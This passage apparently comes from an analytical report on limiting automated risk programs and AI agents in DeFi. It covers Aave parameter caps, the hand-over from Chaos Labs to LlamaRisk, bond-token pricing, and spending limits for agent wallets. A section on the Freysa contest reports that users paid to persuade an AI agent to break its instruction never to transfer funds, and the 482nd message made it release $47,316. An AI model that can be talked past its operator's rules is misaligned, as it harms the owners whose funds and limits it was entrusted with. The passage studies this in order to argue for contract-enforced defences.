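Chaos Labs described the incident as a configuration problem that did not reveal a design flaw. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) attributes it to the off-chain program, which produced values that did not fit a known limit. LlamaRisk had an interest in the answer because it was asking for authority to co-sign such updates at the time, but its explanation is more convincing because the 3% rule was public and fixed. Chaos Labs later accepted responsibility for the update and said that thousands of earlier ones had run without incident. According to LlamaRisk,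 this update was the first from the program that managed the cap, so the earlier ones were weak evidence about that program.

LlamaRisk says a simple check would have caught the fault: before sending an update, confirm that the new cap is above the current exchange rate. The contract could also enforce this check itself. If an attacker inflated the reported rate, the check would block the update and leave the old cap in place, which should be safe for a while.

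LlamaRisk also recommends asking, before approving a new program, what would happen if it sent the most extreme update its limits allow. Proving a clamp works the same way, because the proof assumes the model could output anything. But to find the March fault, the engineer would have to consider both values together and specify what the cap is for, as well as how far each value may move.

### When the automated program stops

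Chaos Labs later gave up its role at Aave. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) reports that Chaos Labs' automated programs had published nothing since 8 April. LlamaRisk took over the work by hand, sharing control with the company Aave Labs through an account that needs both signatures. Neither can act alone, so either can block a change, even an urgent one.

Some settings cannot safely stay still for long. Aave accepts tokens that work like bonds, because each pays a fixed amount on a set date. They become less risky as that date approaches, so a fixed setting will be too loose early on or too strict later. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* proposes a new automated program to manage them. It values a token that will pay 1 at

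$$P = 1 - d\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years left and $d$ is a yearly discount that the program sets. At any given moment, raising $d$ by $\Delta d$ lowers the price by $\tau\,\Delta d$. To keep each drop to at most $m$, the program therefore limits the increase in $d$ to $m/\tau$. With three months left and a limit of 0.1% of the final payment, $d$ can rise by at most 0.4 percentage points per update.

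The program limits only price falls, because these can trigger liquidations. LlamaRisk argues that a rise only makes borrowers' positions safer. But a rise also lets people borrow more, so a mistaken one puts lenders at risk.

This rule runs in a program outside the blockchain. The contracts check the time since the last update, whether the update has expired or is a repeat, and whether the value is in range. A proof about the contracts would therefore cover the range check but not the rule on price falls. If the range check limits each change in $d$ to $r$, it still guarantees that one update lowers the price by at most $r\tau$. LlamaRisk's more recent *Monthly Community Update* describes the new contracts as deployed on Ethereum, with limits set out for the vote to activate them.

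Automated freezes are another fallback. *[ARFC] Aave Risk Framework* describes programs that can freeze a market before people have time to respond, backed by slower human adjustments and a financial safety net. A freeze should normally still let borrowers repay, or it could trap them in loans they want to close.

### Spending limits for AI agents

An agent with its own wallet can send money anywhere unless the wallet's code restricts it. Xia and colleagues describe such restrictions as a function that takes the agent, the proposed transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". Because the state is an input, the rules can depend on how much the agent has already spent and whether its permission has expired.

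Suppose an owner puts $10,000 in a wallet and gives an agent a key that works for 30 days and limits it to spending a total of $100 per calendar day with three listed suppliers. A 30-day period can span 31 calendar dates, so the agent can spend at most $3,100, and only with those suppliers. These limits hold even if an attacker controls everything the agent reads, as long as the agent has no access to the owner's unrestricted key, but they don't ensure that the agent buys anything useful.

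Chainlink's *Aegis Protocol V5* describes a hackathon project of this kind. The project keeps the money in a programmable account, gives the agent a temporary key with set allowances, and passes every transaction through a checking module. The prototype shows how the parts fit together but not how well they work in regular use.

The technical standards for such wallets are still developing. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents were final, although projects often use drafts. They also cite a security analysis that found that two of Ethereum's newer account standards, when combined, allow attacks that neither allows alone. A proof about one account contract may therefore not cover a wallet that uses both standards.

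### Freysa

Freysa was a public contest that tested whether instructions alone could stop an AI agent from releasing money. Its developers launched the agent on 22 November 2024 with the rule that it must never transfer its funds, according to Coinspeaker's *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole* (2024). Anyone could pay to send a message, and whoever persuaded the agent to break the rule would win the whole prize pool.

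The 482nd message succeeded, and the agent released $47,316. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* reports that the first message cost $10 and the price rose by 0.78% with each message, so the winning message would have cost about $420. Most of each fee went into the pool, so each failed attempt increased the prize for the next.

SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the published code, indicates that the ban was part of the model's instructions and that the model decided on transfers. The contract therefore did not enforce the ban. A contract that limited transfers to $500 a day would have kept the first day's loss to $500, however persuasive the message was. That limit would not have suited this contest, though, because the prize was the whole pool.

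Freysa was a single game with a 2024 model, so it cannot show how often current agents would fail. A newer model might refuse all 482 messages, but that would not prove it would refuse the next one. Allen and colleagues expect defences inside models to be inadequate as agents gain more autonomy and access to infrastructure, and call for defences in the surrounding system.

### How tight to make the limits

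Guards use fewer resources than the other methods. A clamp or rate limit needs a few comparisons and a little storage, whatever the size of the model. The owner can keep the weights secret without a zero-knowledge proof and can update them without a new certificate. The proof that a guard works is also short enough for many people to check.

The main objection is that a tight limit may remove the reason for using a model. If the borrowing ratio must stay between 0.75 and 0.751, the model can do almost no harm, but a fixed ratio would work almost as well. Allowing any ratio from 0 to 1 gives the model full control, so the guard protects almost nobody. Guards are most useful when the model can add value within a range whose worst outcome the owner can accept.

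People who manage these limits disagree about where that range lies. Before the February shortage, LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* recommended letting Slope 2 change by more than 4 percentage points at a time so it could respond faster. *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* instead set out a limit of 1.5 points for WETH. *[ARFC] Risk Steward Parameter Updates Phase 3* proposed doubling the permitted step in the loan-to-value ratio to 0.5 points, and *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction &amp; Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* proposed halving the minimum delay for seven settings from 72 to 36 hours. Each change might look modest to a voter, but a setting subject to both could move four times as fast.

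Past data can help with the choice. LlamaRisk tested its rule for bond-like tokens on the history of 16 markets, varying how far the recorded price could drift from the market price before an update. Widening the allowed gap from 0.05% to 0.50% gave borrowers a steadier price and cut the share of time that Aave would have overvalued the tokens from 49% to 29%. But it also raised the typical overvaluation during those periods from about 0.02% to 0.10%.

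The contract can set different limits for raising and lowering a value. In the borrowing example, lowering the ratio from 0.75 to 0.65 at 0.005 a day would take 20 days, which is far too slow in a crash. The contract could let the model lower the ratio for new loans immediately while limiting rises. A faulty model could then stop new lending by setting the ratio to 0, which would lose the lender business but create no bad loans. Moving the liquidation threshold is unsafe in either direction, because a cut can cause borrowers who did nothing wrong to lose collateral, and a rise can leave lenders with too little collateral.
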